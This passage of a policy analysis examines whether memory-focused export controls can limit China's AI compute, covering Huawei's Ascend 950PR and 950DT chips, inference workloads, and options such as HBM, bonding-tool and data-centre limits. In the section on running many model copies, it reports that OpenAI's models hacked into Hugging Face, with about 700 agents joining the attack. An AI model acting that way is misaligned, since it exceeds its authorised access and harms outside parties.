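Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, so a single developer could plausibly get a sixth of them, or 125,000. The developer could also double the whole programme. Its 100,000 950DTs would then spend 80% of their capacity on pretraining and 20% on updates, while 250,000 950PRs generated the rollouts. If half of the generation time is prefill, which the two Huawei chips do equally fast, the developer needs about 30% fewer 950PRs.

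The last column is probably more realistic. Li and colleagues sent the longest conversations to the chips with the fastest memory, and a developer with both Huawei chips would have reason to do the same. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also an assumption, since developers rarely publish it.

Moving pretraining to 950PRs could free more 950DTs than moving rollouts, though. The two Huawei chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so one 950PR can replace one 950DT in pretraining if memory speed does not limit it. A developer with only 40,000 950PRs would then free 40,000 950DTs by moving pretraining, but only 16,000 by moving decode. Rollouts have the advantage that developers have already run them on chips with slow memory.

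### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's text is called distillation. Somala's essay *Ban the H20*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a feedback loop in which reasoning models write high-quality data, developers use it to improve their base models, and the better base models become better reasoning models. He does not estimate how much each cycle adds, so the evidence here is weaker than for rollouts.

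This kind of generation suits slow memory because no user is waiting, the texts are often short, and they don't go out of date when the model changes. In the earlier example of a model with 40 billion one-byte weights, a 950PR can hold the weights and about 350 texts of 2,000 tokens each. Reading all of this takes about 79 milliseconds and adds one token to every text, so the chip generates about 4,400 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would generate a trillion tokens in under three days at peak speed, or in about a month at a tenth of peak. A stronger and larger model would take proportionally longer.

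A developer can also distil a rival's model by collecting its answers over the internet. The rival's chips do the inference in that case, so controls on memory have no effect.

### Agents that do research

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published measurements of how much of its research is done by AI. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the measured work.

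Anthropic did not say how many chips the agents use. The table gives a rough idea of how many 950PRs would run the same number of agents, each with a context of 100,000 tokens. The figures for the smallest model come from the earlier decode example. The next row assumes a model with ten times the weights and ten times the cache. The last row is for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. At half a byte per weight, its weights fit on three 950PRs, with room for about 1,000 conversations because its cache is compact.

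| Model | Tokens a second per agent | 950PRs for 30,000 agents | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion weights, ordinary cache | 18 | 7,500 | 1% |
| 400 billion weights, ordinary cache | 18 | 75,000 | 10% |
| V4.1-Flash, compact cache | 13 | 90 | 0.01% |

All three rows assume peak speed. The last is the least reliable because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has layers that share one cache, and each may have to reread part of it, which would slow every step. But even if the model needed ten times as many chips, 30,000 agents would take only 900. Memory is unlikely to stop a Chinese developer from running research agents at that scale.

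Each agent's speed could be a bigger problem than the number of agents. An agent writing a million tokens in sequence needs about 15 hours at 18 tokens a second and about 6 hours at a 950DT's 45 tokens a second. A laboratory can run more agents in parallel, but that doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the last.

Somala notes that automated research takes inference to run the agents and training compute to carry out the experiments they propose. Some useful research tasks need little compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test based on published papers, in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later. But a new idea about pretraining eventually has to be tested on a large model, and a laboratory with few chips will have to choose which of its agents' proposals to test. People can be a constraint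 too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Many copies of a model that someone else trained

A state can use a model nearly as good as the frontier without training one itself. Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek's published models, and no one can recall them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If open models stay that close, a control that only slows a country's own training delays its access to a given level of cyber capability by months at most.

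Some uses don't need many copies of a model. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) mentions that OpenAI found its own models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages at the time and about 700 joined the attack. Running 1,200 agents would take 3,000 950PRs with the larger model in the table above, but only a handful with V4.1-Flash. The agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's best models, so the comparison does not show that an open model could do the same, but it does suggest that a lack of hardware would not stop a state from trying.

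Other uses grow with the number of copies running. If all 750,000 950PRs ran the 400-billion-weight model in the table, they could support about 300,000 simultaneous agents. That is ten times the number on Anthropic's platform but tiny next to China's workforce. Compact models would allow far more. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. A government that expected this would care a great deal about how many copies its rival could run.

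Claims about military use are harder to assess. Jimmy Goodrich, an export control expert, warned in August 2025 that agents running on H20s could carry out cyber operations and coordinate drone networks at scale, according to TBPN Digest's *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025). The summary gives no numbers. Drones have to react quickly, often without a good connection to a data centre, so large-scale inference on slow chips would probably help more with planning and intelligence analysis than with flying them.

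### Reasons to think HBM still matters for inference

Decode needs more memory bandwidth than any other part of AI work, and it makes up the largest share of all these activities. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main limit on rollout speed. Patel and colleagues relied on this point when they dismissed GDDR and LPDDR in 2025. Substitution does take more chips, about two and a half 950PRs for each 950DT. But Huawei makes more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs, and the extra chips are worth using if their processors would otherwise sit idle.

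Long agent tasks make the problem worse, because the KV cache grows with every step. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the BI-V150 started out ahead of the Huawei chip, but its lead narrowed as conversations lengthened. In Alibaba's production run, answers reached 46,000 tokens, and the longest answer in each step was more than five times as long as the average. Somala accepts that long contexts depend on memory, but he argues that if memory sets the speed, old Nvidia chips are nearly as good as new ones for this work, and China has many of them. Those chips have HBM, however, so his argument supports the value of China's stockpile, not the claim that China can do without HBM. How much the long-context problem will matter depends on how widely developers adopt compact caches like DeepSeek's.

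Another reply is that total compute limits inference just as it limits training. In the most aggressive scenario in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and still produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million chips implies 3.8%. McGuire expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027 while Chinese demand keeps growing. A 950PR that is generating rollouts can't also serve customers or run research agents, so China would have to choose among uses that an American company could pursue all at once.

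This is a strong argument for keeping a lead, but a much weaker one for stopping a country from doing something specific, because 4% of Nvidia's output is still enough to run tens of thousands of agents.

Cheaper inference helps whoever has the most chips. Somala disputes this, calculating that China could run twice as much inference as the United States if controls left it with a fifteenth of America's hardware but its software were 30 times as efficient. He bases the efficiency figure on DeepSeek's R1, which he puts at about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI can copy the methods that DeepSeek publishes, so his calculation would hold only if Chinese laboratories kept their best methods secret, which he says they might start to do.

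### The dispute over the H20

Americans argued about most of these points in 2025, when the government had to decide whether Nvidia could sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with export rules that limited arithmetic speed but not memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory (96 gigabytes) and more bandwidth (4 terabytes a second). According to Somala, the H20 generates 20% more tokens a second than the H100 at peak output.

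Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total for that year at 507,000 chips of all types. After DeepSeek's models became popular, Tencent alone ordered 100,000 to 200,000 H20s, according to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*. The US government banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and later allowed them again in exchange for a 15% fee, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

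Somala and Goodrich wanted to stop H20 sales to China because they thought inference had become a source of capability and power. Somala also warned against delay, because inference chips stay useful for longer than training chips, so China could use every H20 it bought for years.

Leicht makes the most careful case for selling in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, though he doesn't fully endorse it. He writes that a country with only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model, so selling them fits the original aim of the controls, to slow frontier development and not the Chinese economy. China plans to use AI throughout its economy, and a ban on inference chips would look like an attack on that plan. Beijing might respond with sabotage, export controls of its own or a state-run AI project. Sales also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which delays the design of Chinese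 models and Chinese chips for each other.

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia's sales take revenue that Chinese chipmakers could have spent on better training chips. The same reader concedes that the case for selling fails as developers shift effort to reinforcement learning, because inference chips then help to build frontier models. The evidence on rollouts supports that concession. Leicht also admits that the line between training and inference has blurred, but he thinks the distinction still holds for a country with no other chips. China has other chips, including smuggled ones. Leicht calls the resulting objection the "total compute" view, on which each H20 used to answer customers' questions frees a better chip for training.

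The total compute view also applies to the 950PR, but the H20 gave China far more memory bandwidth. The 750,000 950PRs of 2026 have as much bandwidth as 300,000 H20s. A million H20s would have slightly more bandwidth than all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year, with or without HBM. For decode, selling China finished chips with HBM can therefore give it more than it gains from substitutes. McGuire made a similar point about the H200, which the Trump administration decided to allow in December 2025. He calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

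The Chinese government warned companies against using the H20, which McGuire reads as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. According to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of the Chinese debate, some commentators oppose buying Nvidia's chips because the United States can withdraw access at any time, and they cite the H20 as proof.

Leicht's warning about the Chinese economy also applies to memory controls. A government that wants to limit rollouts, research agents and mass deployment has to limit inference in general, and most inference serves ordinary business.

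## How rules aimed at memory could be designed

A rule on AI hardware can restrict memory parts, how fast a chip reads its memory, or how fast it does arithmetic. The limits in the US rule of January 2026 on finished chips cover both speeds. Exporters get case-by-case review for sales to China if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table applies those limits to chips with different kinds of memory. US licensing does not govern the chips that Chinese firms make, so the table includes Huawei's Ascend 950PR and Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 only to test how well the limits sort chips.

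| Chip | Memory | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | HBM | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| GPU in Nvidia's GB200 | HBM | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably close to LPDDR | about 8,000 | 1,600 | Yes |
| DF1000 | 3D-stacked DRAM | 8,320 | 6,400 | Yes |
| d-Matrix Raptor | 3D-stacked DRAM | Unknown | 100,000 | No |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | about 250,000 | At most 150 | No |
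| Older Groq card | SRAM | Several thousand | Almost none | Yes |

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, describes both limits as stand-ins for a chip's ability to train advanced models. They work less well for inference. According to its maker's figures, the DF1000 does about half as much arithmetic as the H200 but reads its memory a third faster, and it is only 100 gigabytes a second under the bandwidth limit. In the decode example, with 40 gigabytes of weights and four long conversations, it could write up to 72 tokens a second for each conversation, compared with 54 on an H200, if it has enough memory to hold the weights and conversations. Its maker's headline figures don't include memory capacity.

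### What each measure covers

A rule on HBM parts applies to memory that crosses a border as a separate product. Because the US definition uses bandwidth per square millimetre, the rule also covers sufficiently fast custom DRAM dies, such as a copy of Raptor's. It does not affect commodity DRAM, SRAM or anything that Chinese firms make in China.

A limit on DRAM bandwidth covers more chips than a limit on HBM, because it applies to the finished chip whatever kind of DRAM it uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts DRAM both inside and outside the package, and gives GDDR as an example of the second. Raptor therefore exceeds the limit by a wide margin, although it has no HBM.

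The definition doesn't cover SRAM. The WSE-3 fails only the TPP limit, because a whole wafer does so much arithmetic, and a smaller SRAM chip could pass. The older Groq card does about 2.3 sixteen-bit operations for each byte it reads. A chip with the same ratio just under the TPP limit could read about 570 terabytes a second, about 120 times as much as an H200.

The definition also leaves out DRAM that a chip reaches over an interconnect (a link to other parts of the system) if the exporter already counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must declare their chips' interconnect bandwidth, but the January rule sets no ceiling on it. A designer could therefore put part of a chip's DRAM behind such a link and stay under the 6,500 threshold. Licensing officers could still refuse the application, since review is case by case.

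TPP covers every chip, whatever its memory, but it says little about decode, as the popularity of Nvidia's H20 for inference in China showed.

### Tighter control of HBM parts

AI Frontiers proposes two main fixes to the control on parts, one of which is to give almost no notice so that Chinese firms cannot stockpile again. It would accept weaker support from allies in exchange for speed.

Rules could also target HBM that smugglers attach to weak processors so that it can pass as part of a harmless chip. AI Frontiers recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security warn chipmakers and packagers about orders for packages that come apart easily, and investigate the Taiwanese and South Korean firms involved. It also supports a 60% increase in the bureau's budget, to $303 million, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 bill that would pay whistleblowers out of the penalties.

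The bureau could also test whether a package has far more memory bandwidth than its processor can use. The ratio of TPP to memory bandwidth in gigabytes a second is 3.3 for the H200, 1.3 for the DF1000 and about 0.6 for the H20. If the bureau treated any package below 0.5 as bare HBM, a smuggler would need a processor with a TPP of 400 to pass off one of the H200's six stacks, which each deliver 800 gigabytes a second. That is 50 trillion eight-bit operations a second, about what makers advertise for the AI unit in a good laptop. The test would stop the crudest decoy processors, but better ones would still be cheap compared with a stack that sells for $4,000 in China.

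Approving the designer is a stronger check. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule generally requires foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. A weak processor from an older manufacturing line may escape that presumption. The bureau could close the gap by requiring an approved designer for every package that contains HBM, however slow the processor is.

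Samsung, SK Hynix and chip packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia would have to apply such a rule, because they see the orders. The rule would have little effect on ordinary electronics, since phones and laptops do not use HBM. Some network equipment uses HBM, and its makers would need approval. The memory makers would lose few sales while the global shortage lasts.

On Epoch AI's figures, perfect enforcement would have removed the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s from Huawei's 2026 output, or 18%, and about 21% of its memory bandwidth. The estimate counts 80,000 chips with HBM smuggled in 2026 and 150,000 made possible by HBM smuggled in 2025. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Perfect enforcement would not have affected Huawei's 750,000 950PRs, which probably have no HBM, and would have given Huawei more reason to make them. Each HBM stack that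 still got through would also become more valuable as models need less memory for long conversations.

### Bandwidth limits on finished chips

The United States could lower the ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes a second or count SRAM bandwidth towards it. Counting SRAM is awkward because every processor contains some, and the SRAM inside an ordinary GPU is already much faster than its HBM. An SRAM capacity threshold would not separate AI chips from others either, because Nvidia's Groq 3 has half a gigabyte of SRAM while AMD sells general-purpose server processors with more than a gigabyte.

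A bandwidth test for chips that run models mainly from SRAM would achieve little. An operator needs 3,200 Groq 3 chips to store one copy of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, and orders that large are easy to notice. A Chinese designer who made similar chips would use up scarce advanced wafers. A lower ceiling on total processing performance (TPP) for these chips would be simpler than a bandwidth test, though the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to define which chips it covers.

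Lowering the ceiling on DRAM bandwidth would affect more products. A limit that excluded chips like the 950PR would have to be 1,600 gigabytes a second or less. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a GDDR card for servers, has a bandwidth of 1,597 gigabytes a second, and the fastest gaming cards use the same type of memory. Nvidia would lose sales to customers who don't work on frontier AI, and Chinese buyers of those cards would switch to domestic ones.

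AI Frontiers argues that controls should track the best chips China can make in large quantities. By that standard, the ceiling on memory bandwidth in 2026 would be at most 4,000 gigabytes a second, the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and the H200 would be too fast to sell to China. But Huawei plans to release a chip with 9,600 gigabytes a second in 2027. If it makes that chip in large quantities, the same standard would allow a ceiling well above today's. Leaner models are a reason to lower the ceiling, because they let a chip with modest bandwidth do more.

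The number of chips sold matters more than the exact ceiling. The January rule caps sales at half of a chip's American sales, counting every unit sold since launch. IAPS estimates that this cap would start at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents and grow by about 150,000 a quarter until American customers move to newer chips. The first 900,000 would have about 4.3 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and 3.6 times as much as that year's 950PRs. For decode, these legal sales would undermine a limit on HBM more than the main Chinese substitute does.

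A government could instead cap the total memory bandwidth China can buy. That would need little new paperwork, since applicants already declare each chip's total processing performance, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power, and an American laboratory tests samples from every shipment.

Conditions on use are harder to enforce. The buyer has to describe its security and its checks on remote customers, but IAPS notes that the H200 has no remote off switch. A buyer that gets several hundred thousand chips in one transaction has little to lose if it is refused the next one. IAPS is equally doubtful about the promise not to delay American orders, which the bureau cannot check without seeing foundries' order books.

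### Controls on tools for stacking and bonding

China can get around a ban on HBM imports by making HBM itself or by bonding DRAM directly to processors. Both need specialized machines, and the United States and its allies control only some of them. The table condenses a list from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes (through-silicon vias) | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
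| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding one whole wafer to another | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

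The controlled steps matter most for HBM, which needs holes through every layer. 3D-stacked DRAM with a single layer depends more on bonding, which no government restricts, according to the list. The control on etching is also incomplete as long as Chinese firms that cannot buy from the American company Lam can buy from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron.

For large chips, the most useful addition to the rules would be machines that bond tested dies. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it can't avoid pairing some good dies with bad ones. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. If a factory bonded two whole wafers of these larger dies, about 1% of the pairs would work. A machine that bonds only dies that passed testing could put nearly all of the good 12% into working pairs, before any losses in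 bonding. The difference is smaller when one of the layers is DRAM, which tolerates defects better than logic does.

These controls need the cooperation of several countries. Applied Materials, KLA and Onto Innovation are American, but EV Group is Austrian, Besi is Dutch and Camtek is Israeli. If only the American firms stopped selling, the others would take the orders. The 2024 rule extends US controls to foreign tools that contain a chip made with US technology. According to AI Frontiers, that covers almost every machine made outside China. But the rule exempts companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar export controls. AI Frontiers suggests withdrawing Japan's exemption as a last resort, but doing so would strain an alliance that other controls depend on.

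Suppliers of bonding machines could lose a lot of revenue. China accounts for 45% of Tokyo Electron's revenue. Chinese customers also made up 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in the first six months of that year. Some customers use the machines for ordinary products, such as image sensors for phone cameras. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, bonds its storage chips the same way. A licence based on the buyer's product would spare most of that trade, but one factory can use the same bonder for flash and for AI chips.

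There is also little time to act. AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Besi's orders suggest that Chinese firms are buying bonders while they can. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. A control that begins in 2027 would mostly limit expansion, repairs and yield improvements, and it would push customers who now prefer Besi's machines toward Naura.

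Epoch AI observed of Huawei's plan to stack logic that Chinese firms can reach the two-layer stage, but that the controlled tools become more important as they add layers. The same applies to memory. Tool controls could therefore hold back tall HBM stacks for years without preventing a chip like the DF1000. They would not affect LPDDR chips like the 950PR, which need neither hybrid bonding nor through-silicon vias. They would have a small effect on SRAM, and only when a designer adds it in extra layers.

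### Restrictions on CXMT

CXMT probably supplies the memory in Huawei's 950PR and makes most of China's HBM. Restricting CXMT is therefore the only option that could affect both Huawei's substitute for HBM and its domestic supply of HBM.

The US government has two lists for this, with different effects. CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, which can restrict US government contracts and makes some customers wary. CXMT is suing to get off the list. Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* reports the company's claims that its memory follows ordinary commercial standards and that the Pentagon relied on an advertisement for "military grade" chips from an unauthorised distributor. Even if CXMT is right, an ordinary memory chip can still end up in an AI accelerator, so its civilian specification doesn't settle whether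 it matters for AI.

Suppliers need a licence to sell anything under US export jurisdiction to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department normally refuses. A footnote to a company's entry can extend this restriction to foreign goods made with US technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes a recent case in which the department listed an AI company without that footnote. McGuire, a former official, argued that without it the listing had almost no effect on the company's purchases of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate worldwide rule already covers those chips.

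For chip factories, the corresponding provision is Footnote 5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in December 2024. Adding CXMT to the Entity List with that footnote would cut it off from American tools and many foreign ones, but not from tools from exempt countries. CXMT could still buy from Japan and the Netherlands, two of its most important sources of equipment, unless those countries cooperated. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT stayed off the list in 2024 partly because of Japanese lobbying for Tokyo Electron. The bureau considered listing CXMT in 2025 and seems to have dropped the idea for diplomatic reasons.

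A listed company can also buy through its subsidiaries. In 2025 the bureau wrote a rule to apply listings to majority-owned affiliates, then suspended it during trade talks with China. According to BIS (2025), the suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

A listing would slow CXMT's growth in HBM but hardly affect the 950PR. Memory for a year's production of 950PRs takes only about 1% of CXMT's capacity, so even if a listing somehow halved the company's output, CXMT could still make nearly fifty times the memory needed. HBM is more exposed because the expansion that SemiAnalysis expects by 2028 needs new tools and higher yields.

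To keep ordinary DRAM from Huawei, the United States and its allies would have to stop CXMT's existing production lines. The closest option is a ban on servicing foreign machines in China, which AI Frontiers recommends for the lithography tools of the Dutch company ASML. Without servicing, CXMT's machines would gradually work less well, but so would those in Chinese factories that make chips for cars and appliances.

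This option would raise the cost of ordinary electronics more than any other. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled and that Apple, Dell and HP were considering memory from CXMT, while American lawmakers asked in July for CXMT to be added to the Entity List. A listing would not forbid those companies from buying CXMT's chips, but it would limit how far CXMT could expand production during a shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would gain from the higher prices, which phone and computer buyers would pay.

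### Limits on compute per data centre

A limit on a data centre's total arithmetic speed applies whichever memory its chips use. The US rule of November 2026 sets such a limit, with a threshold of 12 million TPP for the computing that a data centre provides to companies from China and certain other countries. GDDR cards, SRAM chips and chips with HBM all count towards the threshold if their arithmetic is fast enough for the US controls to cover them.

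However, a cap on arithmetic allows very different amounts of memory bandwidth. The table shows a cap of 12 million TPP filled with one kind of chip at a time. It includes the Chinese chips and the H20 only to show what the measure leaves out.

| Chip | Number under the cap | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| GPU in Nvidia's GB200 | 300 | 2,400 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,500 | 2,400 TB/s |
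| Nvidia H200 | about 760 | 3,600 TB/s |
| DF1000 | about 1,440 | 9,200 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | about 5,000 | 20,000 TB/s |

A company generating rollouts for reinforcement learning could get more than five times as much bandwidth from H20s as from H200s under the same cap. A second cap, on total bandwidth, would prevent this. At 3,600 terabytes a second, it would allow as many H200s as the first cap but only 900 H20s. SRAM chips would need a separate rule, for the same reasons as under a limit on single chips.

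Data centre operators worldwide have to cooperate, because they know who their customers are. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter must be able to show how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers data centres whose customers train models for Chinese companies. Some governments are moving towards similar requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

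The rule delays allied firms and loses them some business. Data centres in Southeast Asia lose Chinese customers or wait for licences. Chip designers based in Israel cannot get "authorised" status under the new rules for foundries and packagers, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. Makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers are barely affected.

The limit does not cover Huawei's chips in China's data centres, and it may help Huawei sell computing time abroad. Huawei's cloud division planned to start doing so with Ascend 950 clusters at the end of November. The US rule is best at preventing Chinese companies from renting the American chips they cannot import. An international agreement could apply the same kind of limit to every large data centre, including those that use Chinese chips, but inspectors would need access to sites in China and the United States.

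More efficient models weaken a limit on HBM more than a limit on compute. A smaller cache lets a fixed amount of HBM serve many more conversations, but each new token still takes about as much arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic too, so a compute limit would still have to fall over time to keep a capability out of reach.

### Counting HBM to verify an agreement

If two countries agreed to limit their AI compute, each would want to know how many chips the other had. HBM looks convenient to count because only a few companies make it. Memory makers would report the stacks they ship, packagers would report the stacks they use and the chips they finish, and inspectors would compare the totals and follow up any gap.

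The exception for older HBM in the 2024 US rule is a small version of this, with a tolerance of 1%. The same tolerance would be too loose for a worldwide count. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, which at eight stacks each would contain about 47 million stacks. One per cent of that is 470,000 stacks, enough for about 59,000 chips with the computing power of some 230,000 H100s, or a quarter of Huawei's output for the year. An error of that size hardly matters to a government that wants to stay far ahead, but it would make a low fixed ceiling meaningless.

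Inspectors would also need to know which chips the stacks went into. Eight stacks on Huawei's Ascend 910C support about 0.8 H100-equivalents, while eight on an average 2026 Nvidia chip support nearly four. Epoch AI expects the difference to grow, with Nvidia getting nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM by 2028. A treaty that limited the number of stacks would therefore favour the side with better processors, which would give China a reason to reject it.

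A bigger problem is that counting HBM would miss chips that use other kinds of memory. In 2026, a perfect count of Huawei's HBM would have led inspectors to 750,000 of its chips but missed its 750,000 950PRs, which account for about 43% of Huawei's computing power in H100-equivalents. Counting ordinary DRAM at the factory would not help, because the 950PR accounts for only about 1% of CXMT's output and the same factories supply phones and servers. Chips that rely on SRAM would not appear in memory records either.

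Counting Chinese HBM without China's cooperation is much less precise. AI Frontiers' and Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese production in 2026 differ almost fivefold. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei does not name the source of its memory. An agreement would need CXMT, XMC and whoever makes Huawei's memory to declare their production and let inspectors into their factories to check it. Unless the inspectors published only totals, Korean and American memory makers would have to reveal how much each customer buys, which they treat as a commercial secret.

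HBM records would be more useful as a second check on a count of processors. Every large AI chip needs one or more big logic dies from an advanced factory, whatever memory it uses. A 950PR contains two, each about 400 square millimetres. If inspectors knew how many such dies the leading foundries made, they could use HBM records to check whether the dies ended up in chips with fast memory or in chips like the 950PR, or whether some were missing. This would require cooperation from both TSMC and SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, and would miss dies made before the count began.

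If inspectors count one kind of memory, chip designers have a reason to use another. A treaty on HBM alone would encourage both sides to build chips with LPDDR or 3D-stacked DRAM, and US companies would have the same motive to avoid HBM that Huawei has now.

### Whether controls speed up China's self-reliance

Critics of export controls argue that the controls create the industry they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that could buy Samsung's HBM had little reason to invest in CXMT's, and laboratories that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Once the US government cut off supply, these buyers had to turn to Chinese suppliers.

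Several facts suggest that export controls encourage China to develop alternatives. Huawei split the Ascend 950 into a chip with slow memory and one with fast memory, probably because it could not get enough HBM for both. According to Epoch AI, the controls lead Chinese developers to do more work on Ascend chips, where they find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. The price of smuggled HBM also shows how much a domestic supplier can charge. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2024 that China had responded to earlier controls by building alternative factories and funding its own toolmakers.

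The bureau replies that China would have done this anyway, since its leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, long before the first controls on AI chips in 2022. CXMT's history is also consistent with a commercial explanation, since it neglected HBM while demand was weak and turned to it when AI made it profitable. Western companies that can legally buy HBM have also designed chips around LPDDR, GDDR and SRAM, because HBM is expensive and scarce. Huawei differs from them in scale, having planned to ship 750,000 chips of this kind in a year when Qualcomm's and Intel's LPDDR cards had barely reached customers, if at all.

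The controls therefore probably sped up the use of substitutes in China more than their invention. Whether that made the controls a mistake depends on how much better off Chinese developers would have been with foreign HBM. If Huawei could have bought all the HBM it wanted, the supply of processors would have limited its output, and SemiAnalysis thought that supply was enough for more than 5 million 910Cs a year. Epoch estimates that with the controls and the substitute, Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1.5 million chips, most of them weaker than a 910C. In the short run, Huawei lost far more compute than it gained from its workaround. The critics' case depends on later years, when domestic HBM, better software and bonded memory could give China an industry that no foreign government can interrupt.

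Selling finished chips is one answer to the critics, and the Trump administration partly adopted it by allowing H200 sales. Chinese companies that can buy better American chips should have less reason to finance Huawei. But Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, so in the near term H200s would add to China's supply without replacing much of it. IAPS equated 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production, using an estimate from before Huawei increased its output. Based on Epoch's later figures, they equal about one year of Huawei's output. The sales might reduce Huawei's revenue once it has chips to spare, and could affect its software sooner if laboratories return to Nvidia's tools.

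The options also encourage different kinds of Chinese self-reliance. A ban on HBM parts helps Chinese HBM makers and chip designers who do without HBM. A ban on bonding tools helps the Chinese toolmaker Naura. Limits on renting American chips abroad help Huawei's cloud business, though they probably matter less to Chinese toolmakers and memory makers than bans on exporting the kinds of products those firms sell.

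### Matching the rule to the aim

A government with a relative aim needs each control to burden its rival more than its own side, and it can accept leaks that would defeat an absolute aim. Verification needs records that both sides can check, whether or not anyone restricts the goods.

| Rule | Relative aim | Absolute aim | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter control of HBM parts | Good while China is short of HBM | Poor, since other memory adds compute | Sales records help |
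| Bandwidth limits on finished chips | Good, if they also limit numbers | Poor, since they do not reach Chinese chips | Tested specifications help |
| Controls on bonding and stacking tools | Good, if allies join before China stocks up | Delay only | Little use |
| Restrictions on CXMT | Mixed: they slow HBM but raise DRAM prices | Poor against LPDDR chips | Little use |
| Compute limits per data centre | Good against renting American chips | Best, if they cover every country's chips | Needs access to sites |
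| Counting HBM | No direct effect | Poor alone | Useful beside a count of processors |

The ratings for an absolute aim are low because China could replace the missing HBM chips with others. If governments wanted to hold Huawei below 600,000 H100-equivalents a year and cut off all of its HBM, foreign and domestic, Huawei could still reach that limit with about 1.2 million 950PRs. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of China's foundry capacity, the country could make processors for more than six times that number, although many of the chips would be poor at decode. Only a limit on processors or on total compute would keep Huawei below 600,000.

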